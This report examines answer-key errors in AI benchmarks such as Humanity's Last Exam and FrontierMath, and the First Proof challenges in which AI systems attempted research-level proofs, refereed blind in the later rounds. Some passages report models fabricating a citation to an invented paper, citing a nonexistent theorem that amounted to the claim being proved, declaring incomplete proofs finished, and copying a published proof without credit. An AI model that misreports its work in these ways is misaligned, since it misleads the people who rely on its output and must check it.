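|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
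| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model scored higher after the repairs, and the ranking stayed the same except for one broken tie. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, gained no more than its rivals. But the gaps between models changed. GPT-5.2, for example, went from seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro to five.

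The weaker models did surprisingly well on the altered items. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on them after repair, but its overall score implies only about 24% on the rest. The filter would produce this pattern, since most sound questions got into the exam because models couldn't solve them. Many faulty questions got in because their keys were wrong, and those questions may have been fairly easy. The pattern could also reflect problems with the revised exam. Models suggested some of the repairs, so the new answers may favour what models tend to say, and the unaltered items include uncertain ones whose keys may still be wrong.

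### FrontierMath's rising error rate

Epoch AI long thought that FrontierMath had few errors. Second reviews of a sample had found mistakes in about one problem in 20, and Epoch AI first estimated an error rate of 7% for the whole collection. When it published Greg Burnham's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

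Some of the errors found next had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI found a fault in the program that marked one Tier 4 problem in January 2026. After fixing it, Epoch AI gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. It also corrected a public problem whose printed statement did not match its answer key. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed.

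Epoch AI then used AI to review the whole collection. On 11 May 2026, it announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. After people had checked the problems thoroughly, Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The rate was 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% in Tier 4, the hardest.

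If the 42% error rate also applied to the sample that reviewers checked before the launch, they caught only about one error in eight. Reading a solution and finding it plausible takes much less work than spending hours solving the problem again.

#### A formula that made no sense

Even a public problem could contain an obvious mistake for months. The problem about the powers of 2 and 3 defined a set of prime numbers *S*ₓ for each number *x*, and then gave its share of all primes as

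*d*ₓ = |*S*ₓ| / |{primes *p* ≤ *x*}|,

where the vertical bars mean "the number of members". But *S*ₓ is infinite, and there are only finitely many primes up to *x*, so the fraction is meaningless. The writer had meant to count the members of *S*ₓ up to some limit *t*, divide by the number of primes up to *t*, and let *t* grow:

*d*ₓ = lim (*t* → ∞) |{primes *p* ≤ *t* in *S*ₓ}| / |{primes *p* ≤ *t*}|.

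Counting the members of *S*ₓ up to *x* would have made the first formula meaningful, but it would not have defined what the writer intended.

Four months after the problem appeared, a reader who had helped choose problems for school competitions found the mistake in about five minutes, which suggests that few mathematicians had studied the public examples closely. The problem's writer corrected the formula but thought the models had basically understood the problem, having heard that some of their methods gave approximately the right answer. A solver can sometimes get past a faulty statement by guessing what the writer meant.

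#### A ceiling made partly of errors

The audit changes how earlier results should be interpreted. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models and found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%, had been solved at least once. It estimated that with more runs of the same models, this share would level off below 70%. With 10% allowed for errors, about 20% of the problems remained out of reach.

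Version 2 corrected or removed 128 problems in those tiers, at most ten of which were public. So between 162 and 172 of the private problems needed no change. If models never got credit for a faulty problem, they had already solved nearly all the sound ones by October 2025. They had probably solved a smaller share, since some faulty problems were solvable. Still, errors must account for much of the apparent ceiling. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. The problems may have been too hard, but wrong answer keys would give the same result.

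Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that version 2 raised all scores and left the rankings similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The record on the old Tier 4 reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* was much lower, at 38%, but only about 30 of the 48 private problems in that tier were sound. If GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 successes were all on sound problems, it had solved about 60% of those.

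Corrections don't explain every increase, though. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that drew on several leaderboards, compares GPT-5.5's scores of about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. It attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The old score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. Removing seven that the model had failed would raise it to 17 out of 41, or 41%. Solving all 12 corrected problems as well would raise it to 71%, but this seems unlikely because GPT-5.5 had failed about 12 of the 29 or so sound problems. Chance or different test settings probably contributed as well.

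### Ambiguous questions

Humanity's Last Exam told reviewers that each question should have one objectively correct answer. The later audits show that this instruction was not enough, and even a carefully repaired question can still be disputed.

One of the repaired questions concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A "draft" model proposes the next token *t*, and a "target" model accepts it with probability

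min(1, *P*_target(*t*) / *P*_draft(*t*)),

where the two *P*s are the probabilities of *t* under each model. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles, as a check on the software. The original key said less than 1, because graphics chips use slightly different routines for the two roles and the results differ a little. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, because the two probabilities are equal in theory.

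The new answer is right about the algorithm, but an engineer who ran the check might well see a rate slightly below 1. Zhai and colleagues classed the fault as an incorrect answer with a faulty explanation. Rewriting the question to specify whether to ignore rounding errors would have been safer.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found similar cases in other tests by using statistics to flag suspicious items and then reading them. Some had duplicate options, and others had answers that depended on a convention. Such items can still be useful for training, where errors average out over many examples, but they are worse in a test because each answer key is treated as correct.

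### Missing and false conditions

A question may also leave out a condition the solver needs, or include a false one. A chemistry question in Humanity's Last Exam described a complex of three protein molecules and three lipid molecules, but used incorrect molecular masses that no lipid could match. With the correct masses, the complex weighs 101,553 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and each lipid weighs 1,501, which fits cardiolipin, a common fat in cell membranes.

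When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty statements by supplying the correct conditions, the models' average confidence in their answers rose by between 1.8 and 11.1 points, depending on the model. Across all the altered items, the gap between confidence and accuracy also shrank, from 63 to 28 points for GPT-5.2. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore seems to have come from the faulty questions. However, the rise in confidence was too small for low confidence to be a reliable sign of a faulty question.

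### Trivia

Some questions are hard only because they ask for an obscure fact or rely on a trick. One in Humanity's Last Exam asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key lists oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists doubt it behaves like a noble gas, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

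FutureHouse responded with a smaller "Gold" set of chemistry and biology questions that both people and AI tools had validated. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original audit also combined human review and AI analysis. Selecting validated questions removes known errors, but only a new audit by different experts could measure how many remain. It also doesn't make the questions test research ability, since a question about the rarest noble gas would test little more than recall even with a correct answer key. The organisers' own revised set, HLE-Diamond, addresses this more directly because half its questions test reasoning.

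### Reviewers' time

Most of these faults remained because hard answers take so long to check. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a worked solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. This rule made it possible to review thousands of questions, but it excused reviewers from fully checking the hardest answers to verify.

After the exam's release, Scale AI offered rewards to anyone who reported major errors. This "bug bounty" brought in more readers, but FutureHouse still arrived at its 29% figure afterwards. Volunteers have to suspect a question before they look into it, and a wrong answer in a narrow speciality may look reasonable to anyone outside it.

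AI-assisted review led Epoch AI to many times more errors in FrontierMath than earlier human reviews had found. After people checked the problems, the final count was higher than the number first flagged. AI reviewers can attempt every problem from the beginning, which few people have time to do. People still need to check their findings, because a model that disagrees with an answer key may be wrong.

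Cheaper automatic checks miss more faulty questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested checks that use the probabilities models assign to each option in a multiple-choice question. The test used 373 questions from MMLU, an older general-knowledge benchmark, nine of which experts had already judged faulty. One check flagged two questions, both faulty. Adding a language model as a second check raised the total to 11, four of them faulty. This is far more accurate than picking questions at random, but the two checks together missed five of the nine faulty questions.

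Errors can also remain in copies of a question after the original is corrected. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* traced mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into later tests built from it, sometimes in many variants of the same question. The builders of those tests had assumed the old answers were correct.

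## First Proof's open challenge of February 2026

First Proof asked for complete proofs instead of the short answers used in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Its 11 organisers, most of them university mathematicians, posted ten questions on 5 February 2026 and invited anyone to try them with AI before the answers came out eight days later.

The organisers wanted a test that AI companies did not control. In Howlett's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (2026), Daniel Spielman, a Yale professor and one of the organisers, complains that employees of those companies write almost all the papers on using language models, and that this makes the papers look a bit like advertising. The organisers received no funding for the project and did no work for AI companies while it ran.

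### Lemmas from unpublished work

The questions came from the organisers' own unpublished work, and most were lemmas with proofs of about five pages or less. Lemmas suit this kind of test because journals rarely publish them alone, so a new lemma is unlikely to be online before the larger paper appears.

The ten questions came from about 20 candidates, with at most one from each organiser. The organisers tested extra questions on public models, which helped them find the limit of what the models could solve. But unlike the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, they did not require models to fail a question before including it, so the design did not guarantee low scores.

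The organisers released the key to their encrypted proofs just before midnight, Pacific time, on 13 February. Before then, an AI system was supposed to produce a proof that met the normal standards of the mathematical literature, without any mathematical ideas from people. The organisers also asked participants to share complete transcripts, but as they acknowledge in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), they did not enforce any rules or grade any answers. The verdicts on the proofs therefore come from the people who wrote the questions, the companies that entered, and mathematicians who discussed the attempts online.

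### Question 6: light sets in a graph

Spielman's question is one of the easier ones to explain. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. Give each vertex *v* a number *x*ᵥ, and let the "energy" of an edge be the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. The energy of the whole graph is then

Σ (*x*ᵤ − *x*ᵥ)²,

summed over all edges *uv*. Now choose a set *S* of vertices and look only at the edges with both ends in *S*. The set is "ε-light" if these inner edges never hold more than a share ε of the total energy, whatever numbers the vertices have. Spielman asked whether there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every graph with *n* vertices has an ε-light set of at least *c*ε*n* vertices, for every ε between 0 and 1.

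In a graph with 100 vertices where every pair is joined, the edges inside a set of *s* vertices can hold at most *s*/100 of the energy, so a set of ten vertices is 0.1-light. Now suppose the graph consists of 50 separate pairs, each joined by an edge. If *S* contains both ends of an edge, we can choose the numbers so that this edge holds all the energy, and *S* is not ε-light for any ε below 1. So for such ε, *S* can include at most one vertex from each pair, or half of the vertices. Letting ε approach 1 shows that *c* can't be more than 1/2.

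The hard part is finding one constant that works for all graphs, including those that mix dense clusters with isolated links. Such a constant does exist. In the organisers' trials, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote that it could not answer the question but correctly showed that *c* could be at most 1/2. Gemini 3 Deep Think claimed to prove that the constant exists, which would have earned it the point on a test that marked only "yes" or "no". Its argument included some correct statements but then became very vague about how to finish, and Spielman doubted that the approach could be made to work.

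### One attempt by public models

On 4 and 5 February, the organisers gave the questions to these two models with two prompts, and in one they told the model not to search the web. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models produced correct proofs only for questions 9 and 10. Both questions were closely related to published work. Question 9 extends a theorem that its author had published with colleagues in 2024, and for question 10, Kolda traced the best answer's main idea to an older paper.

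Several of the failures came from solving an easier problem. Question 2 requires a single function that works for every member of a large family. Some answers built a different function for each member, which is a well-known result, and only some of them pointed out the difference. Question 3 requires a random process that visits a set of states with given long-run frequencies, defined without using the formula for those frequencies. The best answer used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which can produce any frequencies because its rules use that formula.

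Other answers relied on false statements. On question 5, the models stated an essentially correct theorem but gave sketchy proofs, and in one run a model cited an invented paper for the result. On question 7, some proofs misused the Euler characteristic, a whole number that can be computed for a finite shape by counting its pieces with alternating signs. If a symmetry swaps the points of a finite shape in pairs and leaves none fixed, this number must be even. Abouzaid and colleagues describe an infinite space for which this rule fails.

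### What the companies claimed

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions at midnight, a minute after the official answers came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) on 20 February. By then it had withdrawn its claim to question 2 in response to the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still thought five attempts were probably correct and described several others as under review.

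The AI laboratory Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini models. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) count six questions as solved, based on the majority opinion of the experts they consulted. They emailed the proofs to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline and published them five days later.

The table shows the claims as they stood after the corrections of late February.

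| Question | Subject | Public models, one-shot trials | OpenAI's internal model | Aletheia, better of two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shifts of a random field from physics | Failed | Not claimed | No answer |
| 2 | An integral in representation theory | Failed | Withdrawn | Correct |
| 3 | A random process with given frequencies | Failed | Not claimed | No answer |
| 4 | An inequality about polynomials | Failed | Probably correct | No answer |
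| 5 | A theorem in algebraic topology | Incomplete proof | Probably correct | Correct |
| 6 | Light sets in graphs | Failed | Probably correct | No answer |
| 7 | Symmetry groups and manifolds | Failed | Not claimed | Correct |
| 8 | Smoothing a surface with flat faces | Gap in proof | Not claimed | Disputed |
| 9 | Relations among arrays of numbers | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |
| 10 | Computing with incomplete data tables | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |

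Together, the two companies had plausible proofs for eight questions. Only three (5, 9 and 10) appear on both lists, so the systems had quite different strengths. The totals of five and six don't show which system was better, because no panel read both sets of proofs.

Smaller teams did less well. Scott Armstrong, Julia Kempe and Remi Munos used several models to check one another's work and claimed solutions to questions 3 and 10, which they described as still under audit. According to Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026), the public efforts solved only one question beyond the organisers' two.

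### Two disputed proofs

Aletheia's proof for question 8 shows how hard it can be to judge whether a question has been solved. Three outside specialists accepted it before the deadline. A mathematician at Google had reservations, so the team asked for more opinions. In the end, five of seven experts called the proof correct, and the other two thought it left out too much. The weakest part was the step that extends the smoothing from the corners of the surface along its edges, where the public models had also gone wrong.

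None of the seven experts said the argument contained an error, but most found parts of it vague. Feng and colleagues had defined "correct" as publishable after minor revisions, and the experts disagreed about how much revision counts as minor. A journal editor could ask an author to fill in the missing steps, but Aletheia's team had decided not to send the system any follow-up questions. The proof was probably repairable, but it had not been written out in full.

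For question 7, the proof by Aletheia's agent A relied on the mistake about the Euler characteristic. Agent B used another method, and all three experts who assessed its proof for Google accepted it. A later study of automatic proof checking, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), also treats A's proof as invalid and B's as valid. It describes A's error as well hidden and reports that GPT-5.4 struggled to give a precise disproof. Question 7 was also in some ways the most impressive success. One of the organisers had listed it as an open problem in a 2023 book before solving it with colleagues, and Aletheia used about ten times as much computation on it as on any problem it had solved before.

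Some early verdicts changed in the following days. All three experts approved agent A's proof for question 8 after a quick look, but later found gaps in it. Google's team had guessed that agent B's proof for question 7 was wrong, partly because it arrived late and the team had little expertise in the area. The team had also marked a correct answer to question 10 as incorrect because of a misunderstanding with one expert. A count made on the night of the deadline would have been unreliable even with honest and capable judges.

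### How much people helped

OpenAI disclosed that its staff ran an internal model that was still in training and sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts read some of the proofs, the staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some questions they picked the best of a few attempts themselves. OpenAI called the process a "fast sprint" and conceded that it was not a properly controlled evaluation.

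The mathematician Michael Harris, introducing Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* as a guest essay on his blog, objected that this kind of help was strictly against the rules. His objection is strong where staff chose which strategy to retry, since knowing which approach is promising is often a large part of solving a problem, but weaker where they only asked for a clearer explanation. Without a full record, an outsider can't tell how often each kind of help occurred. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers had not kept clear transcripts. OpenAI later added examples to simulate the conversations and described a way to get similar results without human help, but had tried it on only one proof.

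Google's team set itself stricter limits. They pasted in the questions unchanged, then gave each answer to Gemini with a fixed prompt to check the proof, repair small faults and typeset the result. Feng and colleagues say that nobody intervened while the system produced its proofs, and they published the prompts and outputs. However, when both agents gave an answer, people chose the preferred one, which required mathematical expertise. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that selecting from many attempts like this can give a system a huge advantage.

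They also point out that "autonomous" is hard to define. Suppose a reviewer asks an AI system to explain a technical step, and its explanation makes the proof rigorous. Human authors routinely get this kind of help from referees. Feng and colleagues would be inclined to count the result as autonomous if the full transcript were public and the reviewer had supplied no mathematical ideas. But only an expert would know which step to ask about, so the system would still have depended on one.

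Neither published outputs nor an early deadline can prove that an AI worked alone. Google's email shows that its proofs existed before the official ones came out, as Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, confirmed. This rules out copying from the official answers, but not a hint from a colleague during the week. A transcript is better evidence, though a company could publish the transcript of a successful run and leave out the earlier conversations that led to it. The most direct check is to have someone independent run the system.

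The open format also let participants' work leak into each other's attempts, so a question that was new when the challenge opened could be contaminated within days. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos recall that one of their models found a recent online write-up of a theorem very close to the one it needed. They suspected that it came from a competitor and told their models not to use any references from 2026.

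### Failed attempts and too much to read

Google reported Aletheia's two agents separately, and their results show how much selecting the better answer can matter. Agent A solved four questions and agent B solved five, including the disputed question 8. Taking the better answer to each question raised the total to six. Together the agents gave 12 answers, and nine were acceptable under Google's definition.

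The system had already withheld answers it considered unreliable. It gave no final answer from either agent for questions 1, 3, 4 and 6, and in one case the checking prompt had rejected a proof. Feng and colleagues argue that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if they were more reliable, since experts have little time to check them. But the checking prompt classified agent A's proof for question 7 as fixable and produced a "corrected" version that still contained the fatal error.

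OpenAI published an attempt at every question and believed that about half were probably right. It did not report how many tries it made at each question. The number of tries by the public is also unknown, because participants did not have to report failures. Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician who also wrote problems for FrontierMath, estimated that the models had solved about eight questions but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

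Much of that output was hard to dismiss at a glance. Models cited real theorems as if they were stronger than they are, or made a mistake deep in a long calculation. Abouzaid thought no human who understood the terminology would make some of these errors, so a referee's usual sense of where to look is less helpful. Armstrong and colleagues found that models often declared a proof complete too early. Asking another model to audit the proof ruthlessly turned up errors, even when the auditing model could not solve the problem itself. Such audits reduce the reading a person must do but don't replace it.

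### What survives the objections

How much the round established depends on whose account one accepts. The organisers ran their own trials, so there is little reason to doubt that public models could prove two of the ten lemmas in one attempt, using ideas close to published work. If Google's description of its procedure is accurate, an AI system also proved at least three more (questions 2, 5 and 7) without human help, and experts accepted those proofs unanimously. Some of these experts had ties to Google, but the proofs are public, so other mathematicians have been able to look for errors. OpenAI's results add questions 4 and 6, though it is less certain how much of that work the AI did itself.

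Even the more cautious count was a good result for the time. Litt had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models, and he found the overall performance better than that. Abouzaid said that the correct proofs had the flavour of 19th-century mathematics.

It is less clear why the companies did so much better than the public. Howlett lists better unreleased models, better harnesses and undisclosed human help as possible reasons. There is some evidence for the first two. OpenAI's model first solved questions 9 and 10, the same two as the public models, and solved more as its training continued, but staff could also have learned over the same period which hints worked. Aletheia's agent A used the same base model as Gemini 3 Deep Think and solved four questions, while the public models solved two in the organisers' trials, which suggests that the harness made a difference.

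The organisers designed the next round to remove much of this doubt. They planned to pay anonymous reviewers to judge every proof, using grants and donations from AI companies, so entrants would no longer choose their own experts. They also required companies to package their systems so the organisers could enter the questions themselves. Abouzaid said that if the organisers did not run a private model themselves, "it's not clear what we're testing".

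## Blind refereeing of AI proofs in controlled tests

For its second batch of problems, in June 2026, First Proof ran every AI system itself and recruited specialists to judge the proofs without knowing which system had written them. According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level problems that the systems had not seen in training with formal grading by mathematicians. The organisers repeated the exercise in October with ten new problems, stronger models and a different scoring scale.

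### Choosing and checking the problems

The organisers commissioned problems from mathematicians in many fields. Each problem had to need a nonstandard idea and have a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September, and not to discuss their problems with any AI system except through a service that retained no data.

Before the test, each contributor also wrote a statement describing what was new in the argument, how the proof worked and how difficult the problem was. These "pre-registered" statements make it harder to decide afterwards that a problem the models solved was easy.

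In late April, the contributors tried their problems on several leading models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. They dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set, so the trial worked much like a difficulty filter. The trial did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which OpenAI did not offer without data retention.

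A specialist refereed each human proof as well, and some contributors revised their proofs in response. The organisers then picked ten problems, aiming for a balance of fields, places and difficulty.

### Running the systems

Four systems took part, all using only publicly available models. Their developers had to let First Proof publish the code, outputs and logs. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return proofs of up to 12 pages each, with no limit on computation.

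The organisers copied each system to a fresh rented server, started it, collected the results and shut the server down. The software could send requests to AI models and download papers, but outsiders could not connect to it. *First Proof Second Batch* describes the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed". A developer could in theory have written code that asked a person for help over the internet, but that code would have been visible in the published files.

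ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took part without a harness and received each problem with a short prompt asking for a complete and rigorous proof. The other three entrants were harnesses from academic teams. ProofCouncil, developed mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, relied mostly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but also called models from Google and Anthropic. The UCLA Moonshot Harness also used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

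### Four verdicts

The contributors suggested referees, and the organisers recruited three for each problem, 30 in all. The organisers labelled the AI proofs with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each proof to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own judgements.

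A referee could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions if it had a few errors that an author could readily correct, ask for major revisions if it had a flaw that would take significant work to repair, or reject it if it was not clear that the strategy could be saved. The first two verdicts counted as a pass.

The line between minor and major revisions had been unclear in the February challenge, when experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. This time the organisers gave referees a test for any proof with an error or gap. The revision was minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the problem without anyone needing to check the correction, and major otherwise. For example, ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10 received "major revisions" because, although its approach was sound, one referee thought an expert would need between two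 days and a week to rewrite it.

The referees also had to give at least "minor revisions" to any correct and comprehensible proof, however poor its writing or citations. A proof could therefore pass even if a journal wouldn't publish it as written. All the referees of UCLA's answer to problem 7 thought it fell below publication standards, but it passed because the argument was correct.

The organisers knew which system had written each proof when they combined the referees' reports into a single verdict, so this last step was not blind. On ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8, the referees hesitated between major revisions and rejection, and the organisers recorded a rejection. Either verdict would have counted as a fail, and readers can check the published reports.

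Funding creates another possible conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI gave First Proof unrestricted donations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund gave it grants. First Proof spends the companies' money on creating the problems and assessing the answers, including modest research funding for the referees, and pays none of it to its board. For the third batch, the US defence research agency DARPA and Google's charity, Google.org, also contributed. OpenAI was a donor and an entrant in both batches, as was Anthropic in the third. Blind refereeing protects the individual verdicts fairly well, but it gives less protection to decisions about which systems to admit or how to summarise the results.

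### Results and costs of the second batch

The table gives the organisers' verdict on each proof. The costs are for calls to AI models. Momus's cost is an estimate from list prices.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
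| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
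| Passes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. Of the 39 proofs, 17 passed, and only five of those were essentially flawless.

The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it was built on, at about 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, at about 27 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed all four problems on which it spent less than $100, but only two of the five on which it spent more than $300. It spent the most, $951, on problem 4, which no system solved.

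Momus's result may be weak evidence about its design, because its developers found signs that technical faults had corrupted at least four of the harness's calls to its model.

One of the passes, on Problem 3, was for a partial answer. The problem concerns a weighted sum of independent random variables, each of which equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. It asks for which values of *p* the sum is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. The contributors also had only a partial answer. They could prove the statement for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a famous conjecture about sums of real numbers, and they suspected that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil did not make this connection. It proved the statement for *p* = 1/*k*, where *k* is any positive whole number, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least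 6. It also found counterexamples for all values between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees considered this result correct and new, but the full question remains open.

### Problem 2: adapting a known proof

Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a variation on a question about Möbius bands. A Möbius band is a strip of paper with its ends glued together after a half-twist. If the strip is one unit wide, making one is easy when the strip is long and impossible when it is very short. A strip of length √3 folds flat into an equilateral triangle three layers thick, but the layers touch, and a proper band must not touch itself. Slightly longer strips can avoid this. It was conjectured in 1977 that no strip of length √3 or less would work. Schwartz worked on the conjecture on and off for about four years and published a proof in 2025.

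The test problem replaces paper with a material made of triangles. Start with the infinite strip of points (*x*, *y*) with *y* between 0 and 1, and glue each point to its image under

*G*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + β, 1 − *y*).

The result is a Möbius band of length β. The strip is divided into triangles with corners on the border, in a pattern that *G* preserves, and the band is placed in ordinary space without touching itself. Each triangle must stay flat, while its border edge gets shorter and its other two edges get longer. The solver has to prove that the smallest possible length, as a limit, is still √3. Schwartz's published theorem covers only paper, which doesn't stretch, so a solver can't simply quote it.

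To rule out short bands, Schwartz finds two lines across the band whose images in space are perpendicular, lie in one plane and do not cross, like the strokes of a T. He then uses plane geometry to show that β is greater than √3. To complete the proof, he constructs bands whose length is as close to √3 as one likes.

ProofCouncil, UCLA and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all solved the problem by translating Schwartz's published proof to the new setting. ProofCouncil followed parts of the paper line by line, using the same terms and the same letters for the same objects, but never cited it. A journal would probably have rejected its text immediately for this. UCLA's proof cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's, an omission that one reviewer, evidently Schwartz, called "pretty shocking". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper only as background for the second half of its proof, although the first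 half followed Schwartz closely.

Momus did credit Schwartz, but applied the theorem as if it covered the stretchable material too, and failed.

Before the test, Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The three passes belong to the easier case. They show that the systems could recognise the relevant proof and rebuild it under different assumptions, which takes mathematical skill but doesn't require coming up with Schwartz's original idea. The second half of ProofCouncil's proof was more original, building a band from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees.

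### Problem 4: no solution at any price

Larry Guth of MIT contributed a problem about maps between two four-dimensional boxes, *R* with side lengths *R*₁ ≤ *R*₂ ≤ *R*₃ ≤ *R*₄ and *S* with side lengths *S*₁ ≤ *S*₂ ≤ *S*₃ ≤ *S*₄. Suppose a map from *R* to *S* sends boundary to boundary, covers *S* once overall, and never increases the area of a two-dimensional surface. Such a map can't increase four-dimensional volume either, so *R* must have at least as much volume as *S*.

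Guth asked for a proof of something stronger. There is a constant *c* > 0 such that, whenever *R*₁ ≤ *cS*₁, either *R*₃*R*₄ > *cS*₃*S*₄ or

*R*₁*R*₂*R*₃*R*₄ > *c* · *S*₁*S*₂*S*₃*S*₄ · √(*S*₃/*S*₂).

Suppose *S* has sides 1, 1, 100 and 100. Its volume is 10,000, but the second condition requires *R*'s volume to exceed 100,000*c*. The extra factor of 10 is √(100/1).

The systems failed in different ways. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that doesn't appear in the earlier paper of Guth's it named. The theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove, and it deduced the result from there in a few easy steps. UCLA proved a weaker statement that follows from standard facts. Momus relied on two false inequalities, which a referee refuted by scaling both boxes by a factor *t*. The left sides are multiplied by *t*⁴ and the right sides by *t*⁵, so the inequalities can't hold at every size.

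ProofCouncil came closest. Its answer went somewhat beyond the published literature and used some of Guth's ideas, though not the most novel one. It then reduced the problem to a complicated inequality but gave no reason to believe the inequality. This was the most useful of the four answers to a reader because it stated clearly that it had not proved the result.

### Problem 5: a new route to the answer

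Problem 5 describes a string with both ends fixed at height zero. Random kicks disturb it everywhere, its own tension smooths it out, and it receives an upward push wherever its height is exactly zero. If *u* is the height at position *x* and time *t*, then

∂*u*/∂*t* = ½ ∂²*u*/∂*x*² + δ₀(*u*) + random noise,

where δ₀, the Dirac delta function, represents a push concentrated entirely at height zero. The solver has to decide whether the string can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium.

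It can't, but the usual proofs of such facts require a smoother push. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti took four to five weeks to find a proof without that requirement, by comparing how the string behaves from different starting shapes as time goes to infinity.

ProofCouncil found a different proof. It used the stochastic sewing lemma, a tool for adding up many small random contributions, to show that the push has only a limited effect. It then compared the string with an unpushed one, whose equilibrium mathematicians already understand. At any positive time, any set of shapes with probability zero in that equilibrium also has probability zero for the pushed string. This is somewhat stronger than what the contributors had proved, because it holds at finite times and not just in the limit. A classical argument then gives uniqueness. All three referees called the proof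 essentially flawless.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also claimed a complete proof, but at the central step it cited a result that holds for almost every starting shape as if it held for all of them. The referees noted that a non-expert would have trouble spotting this error. Running ProofCouncil on this problem cost $313, compared with $11 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Of the problems in the batch, this one makes the strongest case for paying for a harness.

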